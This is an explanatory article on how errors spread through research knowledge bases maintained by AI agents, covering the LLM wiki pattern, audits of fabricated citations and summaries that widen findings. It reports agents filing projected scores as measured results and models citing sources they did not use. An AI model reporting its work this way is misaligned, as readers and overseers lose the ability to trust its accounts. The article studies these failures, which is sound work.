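# Error propagation in research knowledge bases curated by AI agents

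## How AI agents build and maintain a research knowledge base

A research knowledge base is a growing collection of stored pages or claims about a field that people consult repeatedly. Encyclopedias, review databases and laboratory wikis have long served this purpose, but they have usually been hard to keep current because new papers arrive faster than volunteers or staff can revise old pages. In 2026 a number of researchers and hobbyists handed this upkeep to AI agents, which are language models that can open files, run searches and write over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent reads a paper, writes a summary page, sometimes grades how certain the findings are, and links them to what the base already holds. People and other language models then rely on these pages, and the models may never open the paper itself. If the agent misreads the paper, its mistakes reach them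 in the same way as correct findings.

### What the base contains

Suppose a paper reports that a training method, M, cut deceptive answers from 20% to 14% in one language model on one test. This is a claim, meaning a single statement that can be true or false. The drop is six percentage points, or 30% of the original rate, and the paper has evidence for it only in that model and on that test.

A knowledge base can hold this claim in several places. The paper itself sits in a folder of unaltered sources, and a summary page gives the result in the agent's own words. A page about method M and a page about deception each repeat the result in a line and link to the summary. An index lists all of these pages with a short description of each. The claim may also have a confidence label, which is a grade, percentage or word indicating how far to trust it. Such labels are useful to the extent that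 they are well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often such claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims labeled 70% should be true.

Some entries are derived claims, which the agent infers from other entries rather than reading them directly in a source. For example, the agent may read about method M in one paper and a rival method in another, then write that M is better. In the knowledge base, this comparison may look just like a reported result. Readers can tell the two apart by checking each entry's provenance, the record of which source, passage, agent and step produced it.

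The usual alternative to a knowledge base is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds the passages in a collection of documents that best match a question, and a model uses them to write an answer. RAG doesn't store the model's conclusions, so a misreading of the paper on M affects only one answer, and the next question starts again from the paper's text. An agent building a knowledge base reads each paper once, in advance, and stores its conclusions. This saves work and lets an answer draw on connections between papers that no single search would bring up together, but a misreading stays in the knowledge base until someone finds it.

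### The LLM wiki pattern

The best-known design comes from *LLM Wiki*, a short text that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published in April 2026 for readers to paste into their own coding agents ("LLM" stands for large language model). The design has three layers. The first is the raw sources, which the agent reads but never changes. The second is the wiki, a folder of linked text files that the agent writes and the human only reads. The third is the schema, a file that tells the agent what a page should look like and which steps to follow. The human chooses sources and asks questions, and the model does what Karpathy calls "everything else".

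Ingestion is the step in which an agent reads a new source and adds or changes entries based on it. In the workflow Karpathy sketches, the agent reads the source, discusses the main points with the user, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises the pages on every person, thing or concept involved, and adds a line to a running log. One source might affect 10 to 15 pages, so a misreading of the paper on M could spread to a dozen pages before the agent opens its second paper. Karpathy prefers to ingest sources one at a time, reading the summaries and checking the updates, but also allows for batches with less supervision. The choice matters because, in a batch, the first person to read a page closely may already depend on it.

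To answer a question, the agent reads the index, opens the pages that look relevant and writes a reply with citations. Iusztin (2026), in *Build an LLM Wiki from First Principles*, calls this progressive disclosure, in which the agent moves from the index to the details without having to load the whole collection. Karpathy says the index alone works well up to about 100 sources and hundreds of pages, and that beyond this the wiki needs a proper search engine.

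The agent can also save its own answer or analysis in the base as a new entry, which is called write-back. Karpathy recommends this because a good comparison or a newly noticed connection otherwise disappears into the chat history. The agent may then base a later answer on the saved one, which is itself based on summary pages of papers. In a comment under Karpathy's text, the user lidorshimoni asked how to prevent hallucinations, statements that a model makes up, from "slowly becoming the 'ground truth'" as the agent repeatedly rewrites pages. The comment suggested adding to pages without ever overwriting them and tying each claim to a verbatim quotation from the raw source.

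The third operation is a periodic health check, which Karpathy calls linting, after the programs that scan code for likely faults. The agent looks for contradictions between pages, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that nothing links to, concepts that lack their own page, and gaps that a web search could fill. Checking thoroughly for contradictions takes a lot of work because every page must be compared with every other. A wiki of 500 pages has 124,750 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the page count.

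Another commenter on the same page, hmbseaotter, described a scheme that requires less checking. At each ingestion, the agent compares the new claims only with the 8 to 15 pages they touch and grades any conflict as soft, a mismatch of scope, or hard. A hard contradiction stops the run, and a simple script blocks further changes until a person resolves it. A wider check later covers the pages that have changed since the last one and their neighbors in the link graph. The commenter concedes that two old pages that never fall into the same neighborhood can contradict each other unnoticed until someone requests a check of every page.

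A larger gap in linting is that none of the checks on Karpathy's list compares a page with the source it summarizes. If a dozen pages copy the same wrong figure from one summary, they agree with each other, so a search for contradictions won't find the error.

The pattern spread quickly. Nous Research's *Karpathy's LLM Wiki* packages it as a skill, a set of instructions that the company's Hermes agent loads when a user asks for a wiki. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026), from the University of Notre Dame, turns it into a template for research groups. Links in the template are labeled to show whether one page "supports", "criticizes" or "extends" another, and every log entry names both the human and the agent responsible. Before saving, the agent must complete a checklist that requires every number to be backed by real program output.

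That last rule addresses a failure Saboia Moreira and Sweet had seen in one two-author project. The wiki recorded two experiments as covering all 20 questions, but a later audit found that only 14 answers in one and 12 in the other rested on evidence. After a fix, both rose to 18. Saboia Moreira and Sweet say the agents had filed projections as measured facts. This is one project, and its records are private, but linting would have trouble catching this kind of error because a projected score and a measured score look identical on the page.

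The original pattern has no confidence labels. Saboia Moreira and Sweet point to an extension, LLM Wiki v2, that scores claims for confidence and replaces stale claims with newer, higher-confidence ones. Their own template keeps the old claim in place so that later readers can follow how the group's view changed.

### Whether a wiki beats searching the sources

The extra machinery is worth having only if it produces better answers, which Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) tested. The post covers what agents carry over from one session to the next. It distinguishes between raw transcripts of past sessions, notes an agent chooses to keep, a wiki that organizes such material by topic, and the short text an agent receives at the start of every session. It also describes "dreaming", in which an agent reviews its records between sessions to correct and rearrange what it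 has stored.

Anthropic tested the wiki on about 350,000 internal company documents, or some 420 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026). *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the post, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions when it had both the wiki and search, and 53% when it had search alone. The wiki brought no clear gain on another task, where finding one document was mostly enough to answer the question. Building and maintaining the wiki also took computation that plain search does not need.

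An eight-point difference on 25 questions is small, equal to about two more questions with full marks if every question counted equally. The better arm also kept its access to search, so the test supports adding a wiki to the sources but doesn't show whether a wiki could replace them.

Other experiments in the post bear more directly on error. 박 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 on a series of database questions, each in a fresh session, when it could keep notes. But the agent learned the correct answer after every question, so it could check its notes against that answer. An agent that summarizes papers gets no such feedback. Even with this feedback, the older model Sonnet 4.6 wrote down only untested guesses, according to 杨, whereas Opus 5 recorded rules it had verified.

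In a second case, Claude was playing the video game *Pokémon Red* and noted the wrong position for a building. Because of that error, it fell into the same trap over and over. 杨 reports that a round of dreaming compared the note with the original log, found the mistake and corrected the note. This repair was possible only because the log still existed.

Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reaches the opposite conclusion about design. The post, published on the blog of the software vendor Hatchery, reports that an agent searching its own raw event logs beat specialized memory systems on the major benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing with strong models. Kumar argues that any summary discards information before anyone knows what the question will be, so compression should wait until the question arrives. These benchmarks test whether an agent can recall its own past,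 not whether it can synthesize a scientific literature, so both results can be correct. Together they favor a knowledge base that keeps its sources easy for the agent to access, both for accuracy and for later correction.

### Two systems at different scales

The Large Knowledge Model (LKM), which the Beijing company DP Technology built with several Chinese universities and institutes, is at one extreme. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Knowledge Model* that it holds about 1.4 billion claims from preprints and journals across the major sciences. It has no encyclopedia-style pages at its core. For each paper, a language model first extracts the problem, the conclusions and the open questions. It then reconstructs the reasoning and premises behind each conclusion, and marks strong and weak points. Finally, it rewrites each conclusion and premise as a statement that makes sense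 outside its original paragraph. The procedure produced twelve chains of reasoning, five strong points and four weak ones from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. One weak point is that the translation results come from single runs.

A claim like the one about method M is most likely to lose its qualifier, "in one model on one test", at the rewriting step, when it is taken out of its paragraph. LKM stores such conditions as separate objects attached to the claim. In an audit of 100 papers, Huang and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in just under 1% of extracted objects, and they acknowledge that extraction errors pass into everything built on those objects. The scores on LKM's search results only rank the results and do not indicate scientific confidence.

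There is some evidence that this kind of extraction helps. Huang and colleagues gave a writing model the same retrieved papers with and without the reasoning extracted from the top three. Adding the reasoning raised citation F1, which combines how accurately and how completely an answer cites its support, by a little over five points on each of two question sets. With GPT-5.4 answering the questions in both cases, using LKM instead of ordinary web search raised scores by about three points on a chemistry benchmark and four on a general science one, but by less than half a point on medical questions.

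So far LKM contains only what models have extracted from papers. Huang and colleagues plan to add write-back, so that agents would return their own observations, failures and conclusions, with provenance and verification attached, for other agents to use.

The Longterm Wiki is far smaller and closer to an ordinary encyclopedia. Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and estimation, began it as an experiment to have language models write an entire reference work on AI safety, covering risks, technical approaches, policy, organizations and people. It is openly opinionated and aims for roughly the median view among longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote most of it. In February 2026 it had 641 pages, including 62 on risks and 99 on organizations.

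A basic page cost about $3 to $6 to produce and a more polished one perhaps $10 to $30. At the basic rate, all 641 pages would cost about $2,000 to $4,000, less than many organizations would pay for a single commissioned report. Claude also scored pages for quality and importance and filled them with percentages and letter grades. Any of these without a citation may well be Claude's guess, but readers can easily mistake a precise number beside a claim about AI risk for a measurement.

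The Longterm Wiki now carries a notice that it has not been actively maintained since May 2026. Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the work of maintaining them grows faster than their value, and that agents reduce this work to almost nothing. But someone still has to run the agents, pay for them and care about the outcome. In February, the wiki's most recently updated pages included an analysis of Anthropic's valuation based on that month's funding round. Figures like these go out of date within months, while the page and its scores still look finished.

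### Errors that are copied and errors that grow

An error in a knowledge base is an entry that is false or goes beyond its evidence. Errors can arise when an agent accurately summarizes a source that is wrong, or when it misstates a source that is right. An error propagates when it spreads to other entries or into the work of a reader or another model.

Suppose the agent misreads the paper on method M and writes on the summary page that deceptive answers fell from 20% to 4%. It then copies the wrong figure to the page on M, the page on deception and the index. Every copy contains the same error, so anyone who learns the true figure can search for "4%" and correct them all.

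Now suppose the agent gets both numbers right but leaves out the conditions. The summary page reads "M reduces deception in language models". The page on deception, drawing on the summary, lists M among methods that work. A user asks how to make a different model more honest, the agent recommends M, and write-back saves the recommendation as a page. At the next check, three pages support M, so the agent raises its confidence label from "medium" to "high", although all three derive from one paper. Each step looks reasonable given the page before it, but the error grows until the last entry claims far more than the original result, which came from one model on one test. This error is also much harder to find than a wrong number, because the wording changes each time and there is no specific value to search for.

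Either kind of error can enter or spread at several points, and the terms for these are as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation hallucination | A model produces a reference to a work that does not exist | The page on M cites a follow-up study that nobody wrote |
| Unsupported citation | A reference to a real work that does not say what the entry cites it for | The page cites the original paper for an effect "across models" |
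| Label inflation | A rise in a claim's confidence label without new independent evidence | "Medium" becomes "high" because three pages repeat one paper |
| Entity merge | A decision that two names or records refer to the same thing | The agent treats M and a later variant as one method, and M's page takes on the variant's results |
| Leakage | The survival of an entry after the withdrawal of the evidence it needed | The journal retracts the paper, but the recommendation to use M remains |
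| Feedback loop | A cycle in which the base's output returns to it, directly or through other texts, as apparent evidence | A blog post repeats the wiki's view of M, and the agent ingests the post as a second source |

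## References that do not exist or do not support the claim

On the invented page about method M, one citation is to a follow-up study that does not exist. A language model can produce such a reference without malfunctioning. It writes one token at a time, based on what is likely to follow the text so far, and references have a predictable format: a few surnames, a year, a title in the field's vocabulary, a venue and some page numbers. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe how models combine names, terms and venues that often occur in the same field. The most likely text is usually the correct reference if the real paper appeared many times in the training data, but the model writes something in the same format even if it did not. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), training on human feedback can make this worse, because it penalizes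 "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed answers.

Fabricated citations are more common on less familiar topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. It made up 35 of its 176 citations. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Most research knowledge bases cover fields closer in size to the last two.

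The phrasing of the task also affects whether a model fabricates citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an audit of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. When the prompt didn't ask for references, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, so every fabrication in the audit followed a request to cite. The schema of an LLM wiki often includes such a request, for example a rule that each claim must have a source. An agent with the paper open can follow that rule honestly, but an agent adding background from memory must also cite a source and has none in front of it.

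The alarming early figures came from models citing from memory. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, pooled six studies in which early ChatGPT models fabricated 51% of 732 citations. Agents that maintain a knowledge base can usually search, which helps a great deal. *MagTrace* (2026), a project that uses models to trace published findings on magnetic order in materials, scored citations on whether the paper exists, is eligible and supports the claim. Citations from memory scored 0.425, those made with one search scored 0.812, and those from a full research agent scored 0.867. For a quarter of the findings that could be checked, none of the titles the model cited from memory led to a real paper.

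### Copied references

Search can also bring errors into the knowledge base, because some of the papers an agent finds have errors in their own reference lists. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a well-known paper on image classifiers, in 16 conference papers. They traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions. The button gave the wrong title to anyone who clicked it, so the error could spread without a language model.

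Other copied references are to papers that do not exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 paper on "distraction-based" jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. More than one published paper cites it. An agent that looks it up in Google Scholar will find the entry and may take it as confirmation that the paper exists.

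*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar case at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. A false reference in a 2025 paper matched, word for word, one in the first version of an earlier preprint on endoscopy, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari infers that a language model had learned the error from its training data. That's possible, but the NeurIPS authors or their software could equally have copied it straight from the preprint, and one case can't show which happened. For a knowledge base, how the error spread matters less than the fact that it remained in the NeurIPS paper despite the correction to the preprint.

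### Five kinds of false reference

Ansari's study classifies 100 false references that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

| Type | Share | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | Authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented | "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatars, in a real journal that never ran the article |
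| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | Real and invented details are mixed | The authors of a real 2020 paper on power systems, with the wrong title and page numbers |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A working link or number belongs to a different paper | A valid preprint number attached to an unrelated title |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2% | The model left a template unfilled | An author named "Firstname Lastname" |
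| Semantic hallucination | 1% | A plausible title fits the field but matches no work | A 2023 title on interpretability credited to "Nanda, N." |

These shares describe the most obvious fault in each reference, as judged by one person. Ansari also reports, as a critical finding, that all 100 references combined at least two kinds of failure, but the coding procedure largely guarantees this result because it gave every reference a secondary label. Overlap between the labels is also hard to avoid, because almost any fabricated reference will have a plausible title.

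Identifier hijacking, in which a reference carries the real identifier of some other paper, was the main fault in four references and a secondary one in another 29, so it affected about a third of the references. Linardon and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4o's output, where 21 of the 33 fabricated references that came with a DOI (the permanent number that publishers assign to an article) led to real but unrelated articles. A checker that only tests whether the link opens will pass all of these. Worse, an agent that follows the link to fill in a missing source page will write an accurate summary of the wrong paper.

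### How common they are in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, based on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives, arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, used a language model to set aside websites and other non-academic sources, and looked up what remained in Google Scholar.

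Some genuine references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the excess over the failure rate from before chatbots. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Projected to the end of the year, this gives a statistical estimate of 146,932 false references in 2025 across the four collections, but it doesn't identify which references are false. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the team had checked a 10% sample. The excess was larger in fields where authors used language models more, which supports language models as the explanation, though a change in what people cite after 2022 could also have contributed.

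In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second biomedical audit in *The Lancet*. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that they checked 97.1 million references from PubMed Central against four databases and called a reference fabricated if it appeared in none of them. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

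Three teams audited references in papers from computer-science conferences that would supply many of an AI safety knowledge base's sources. Sakai and colleagues took every paper from six conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its chapters in 2024 and 2025, matched the cited titles against databases, and checked the unmatched ones by hand. Xu and colleagues did much the same for eight machine-learning and security conferences. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (*Phantom References*, 2026) built RefChecker, a program that looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it cannot resolve.

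| Audit | Sample | What counts as false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references, 2020–2025 | Title in no database, beyond the earlier baseline | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references with PubMed identifiers, 2023–early 2026 | Work in no database | 0.36% of papers in early 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers, 2024–2025 | No such work, or a similar one with at least two key details wrong | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
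| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 papers, 2020–2025 | Untraceable work, or seriously wrong details | 0.89% of papers on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | No such work, or a substantially different author list | About 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had two or more |

### Why the rates differ

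The audits all found that the problem grew quickly in 2024 and 2025, but their rates differ widely. Part of the difference comes from whether the rate is per reference or per paper. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% per reference means about 14 false references per hundred papers.

For the same archive, Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 invented references per hundred papers in late 2025, a difference of more than twentyfold. Most of the difference probably arises because they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out some 28 million of the 125.6 million in their papers. An invented work has no PubMed record, so a false reference can carry an identifier only if the number is wrong or belongs to another paper. Most invented references are therefore probably among those they excluded. Their Lancet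 figures are good evidence of a trend but a poor estimate of the total.

In another direct comparison, on NeurIPS 2025 papers, GPTZero found false references in about 1.1% of those it scanned, while Russinovich and colleagues found at least two in roughly 5%, using a definition they call conservative. They count a real title with substantially wrong authors as false, but GPTZero's hundred cases include some of those too. GPTZero published only cases that its staff had confirmed, whereas Russinovich and colleagues report "likely" hallucinations. Without a common set of references checked by both, it isn't clear whether GPTZero missed many false ones or Russinovich and colleagues flagged too many.

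The rate also varies by field. It was nine times as high on SSRN as on bioRxiv. Among the conferences Sakai and colleagues audited, EMNLP 2025 had the highest rate (3.7% of papers), and language model safety and alignment was one of its more affected research areas. That area was new to the conference, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that organizers may struggle to find qualified reviewers for emerging topics. A wiki on alignment would therefore draw on one of the more affected literatures.

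The remaining difficulty is false alarms, whose number grows with the size of the collection. Suppose a knowledge base has 100,000 references, of which one in 500 is false. A checker that catches all 200 false references and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones will raise 998 false alarms, so only about one flag in six is correct. In practice, of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, 51% were valid and another 19% pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Sorting them took 16 people about a month. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, likewise found that most suspicious references were harmless variants or ordinary mistakes, and confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

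Sakai and colleagues found that counting the flagged references in each paper partly helps to distinguish false references from parsing errors, which rarely occur many times in the same paper. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a false one, compared with 61% of those with four flags and every paper with nine or more. But the count is little help for most affected papers, which contain only one or two false references among dozens of good ones.

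Asking a model whether a reference exists cannot replace looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement between models is more informative. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that 95.6% of citations were accurate when three or more models produced the same one, compared with 16.5% without that filter. However, the filter favors famous papers and would fail if several models had learned the same false reference from the same published source.

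Dedicated reference checkers are improving and are cheap to run. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper. At that rate, checking the reference lists of all the sources in a 10,000-source knowledge base would cost around $400. *HALLMARK* (2026) provides 2,526 test entries covering 14 kinds of error, so users can compare checkers before trusting one. Paying a person to decide which flags are right is still the expensive part.

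### Real sources that do not support the sentence

All of these checkers test only whether the cited work exists. If a sentence claims that "M works across models" and cites the original paper on method M, they will pass the reference even if the paper doesn't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations like this both more common than invented references and harder to detect.

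In *MagTrace*, search made contradicted claims less common, but not rare enough to ignore. Where the cited paper existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of citations from memory, 5% after a single search and 7% with the full agent. In both conditions with search, more abstracts failed to address the claim than contradicted it, although some of the full papers may have addressed it.

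Research agents that write long reports face a harder task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results from two benchmarks. On DeepResearch Bench, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 100 citations would contain 22 unsupported ones if written by Deep Research and six if written by Claude. The other benchmark, DRACO, uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality, but that score comes from grading answers against rubrics, so it is not directly comparable with the DeepResearch Bench results.

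DeepResearch Bench dates from 2025, and systems have changed since then. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a research question is still open. Six systems received the same set of real papers and described how closely each matched the question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems reviewed their own claims, they caught 21 of those 26 errors but also discarded three of the 12 correct claims. In a knowledge base, a false near match could cause an open problem to be marked as solved, with a real paper cited as proof.

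Agents sometimes cite sources they never used. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports an experiment in which models could answer either from the passages in front of them or from memory, but the passages could not support the remembered answer. The four larger models, all open and with 3 to 14 billion parameters, attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as when they had used the passages. Answers from memory made up between 8% and 20% of the claims traced to either the passages or memory. These models are small, and the rate for current agents could be much lower, but the experiment shows how a citation can suggest that a model used a source when it did not.

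The error rate also depends on the stage at which the agent writes the sentence. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source multi-agent research systems and compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if its input did not support it, if it relied on uncited input, or if it omitted any citation it needed. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in roughly 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarized all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62%. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 85% of that report's errors. About 31% of the errors it introduced were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation errors.

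Hirsch and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the rates are approximate. The gap between 15% and 62% is too large for the judge's errors to explain, although the agents also ran on different models. The gap suggests that in an LLM wiki, summary pages of single papers are safer than pages on a method or concept, which combine many papers and need closer checking. Hirsch and colleagues also told the final agent to avoid uncited information and gave it raw excerpts instead of another agent's notes, which together raised the share of properly supported claims by 5%.

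Checks of whether a source supports a claim are also unreliable. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a checker inflates the apparent error rate severalfold if it reads only the beginning of a cited passage. It also reports that a threshold tuned on easy examples to catch 90% of bad citations caught only 37% of the citations that human readers had labeled unsupported. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models as judges on a deliberately difficult set, where 98% of the links worked and 79% of the sources were relevant, but only 18% supported the stated fact. The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with no statistically clear winner. Storing the exact passage behind each claim makes support easier for both people and models to check.

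### Whether a false reference invalidates the work

After GPTZero published its findings, the NeurIPS organizers replied that even if 1.1% of papers contained incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". Their example was an author who gives a model a partial description of a real paper and asks it to format the reference. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the reply at length.

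That explanation fits Ansari's second category, which mixes real and invented details. It fits less well with the largest category, the two-thirds of references that had no overlap with any real work. A model could have garbled the description of a real paper beyond recognition, but at least some of these references probably didn't start from a real paper. Ansari also argues that references supply evidence, give credit and let readers trace a finding, and that a false reference does none of these.

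The organizers are still right about many papers. If a paper proves a theorem or reports an experiment, one nonexistent reference in its survey of related work does not affect that result. The defense is weaker when the argument depends on the references. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) singles out papers in which citations function as data. Literature reviews are the clearest example, and Topaz and colleagues found that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other publications. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

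A knowledge base consists almost entirely of summaries of other work, so it has no experiments of its own to rely on when a reference is wrong. Its references also work as links, which lets a false one spread. In print, the imaginary follow-up to the paper on M would mislead people who read the sentence citing it, but in a knowledge base it can also get its own page once the periodic health check lists it as missing. The agent searches for the follow-up and may find a Google Scholar entry for the nonexistent paper, or an unrelated paper whose identifier was used in the false reference. It files what it finds and links the new page to the pages on M and on deception. Anyone who then checks how well M has held up will see two studies, although only one exists.

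Conferences have become stricter than the NeurIPS reply suggests. According to GPTZero, NeurIPS's policy treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting or revoking a paper. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, hired GPTZero to check future submissions. ICLR's 2026 screening led the organizers to reject papers without further review, but *HALLMARK* notes that ICLR also reported a significant false-positive rate.

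ACL took the strictest action, desk-rejecting over 100 papers already accepted to its 2026 conference because they cited literature that does not exist. During final checks, an automated system flagged possible problems and senior organizers confirmed each one (ACL, 2026). The papers were rejected whether a person or a model had written the references. ACL later ruled that authors must go through the normal resubmission process.

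Sakai and colleagues had argued against this kind of penalty in a paper in the same conference's proceedings. Their audit showed that authors can pick up a false entry from a standard database without using AI, and they proposed giving authors a checking tool before submission and letting them correct what it finds. ACL's rule is harsh on someone who copied one bad entry from Google Scholar, but it makes more sense as protection for later readers, because a reference to a nonexistent paper is useless to them whatever its source.

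The operator of a knowledge base can use the same two steps, an automated flag and then a human check, before publishing a new page. It matters little who is to blame for a reference that fails, since the agent can delete it. But the sentence that the reference was supposed to support remains, and somebody still has to find out whether it is true.

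## What changes when an agent summarises a paper

An agent can cite a real, relevant paper and still not represent its findings faithfully. In the invented example, method M cut deceptive answers from 20% to 14% in one model on one test. An agent might shorten this to "M reduces deception by 30%". The arithmetic is right, but the summary omits the starting rate, the model and the test.

The table shows six ways a summary can depart from its source. For the last three rows, suppose that the paper also forecasts a result for a larger model, leaves out how many questions the test had, and reports a second run that went less well.

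| Departure | In the paper | On the summary page |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The drop appeared on one test | "M cut the model's deceptive answers from 20% to 14%" |
| Widened claim | One model became less deceptive | "M makes language models less deceptive" |
| Relative change alone | From 20% to 14% | "M reduces deception by 30%" |
| Projection filed as a measurement | "We expect about 10% in a larger model" | "M brought a larger model down to 10%" |
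| Gap filled from training | No number of questions given | "On a test of 1,000 questions, M..." |
| Omitted contrary result | A second run fell only from 20% to 19% | Only the first run appears |

Readers who mistake the 30% relative reduction for percentage points will expect five times the real effect. Others may apply it to a model that deceives in only 2% of its answers, where a 30% cut would remove 0.6 percentage points even if the effect carried over.

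The invented question count is the easiest of the six to catch, because a search of the paper won't find it. The 10% figure is harder, because a search does find it, and only the surrounding sentence shows that it is a forecast. The wiki in Saboia Moreira and Sweet's project had this kind of error. The missing second run is harder still, because the page doesn't mention it and so gives the reader nothing to search for.

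### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Of the changes a summary can introduce, researchers have measured the widening of claims most thoroughly. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. A conclusion counted as generalized if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action.

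One abstract, for example, concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such youths and omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The next table shows how many summaries had one, first after a plain request and then after a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

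| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The warning made most models worse, and across the abstracts it roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Claude was the exception, as none of the three Claude versions produced summaries that differed significantly from the original abstracts. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had matching summaries written by specialists in a digest for other doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the models' summaries had nearly five times their odds of containing a generalized conclusion.

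These counts measure changes in wording, and not every change is a mistake. "M reduces deception" counts as generalized only because it is in the present tense, which encyclopedias normally use. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader statements were justified. The wording still matters in a knowledge base because the agent writes other pages from it, and any confidence label on the page then applies to the broader sentence.

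The cause is uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings rewards confident, widely applicable answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models rate unquantified claims as more credible than people do and so overuse them.

### Newer systems and longer reports

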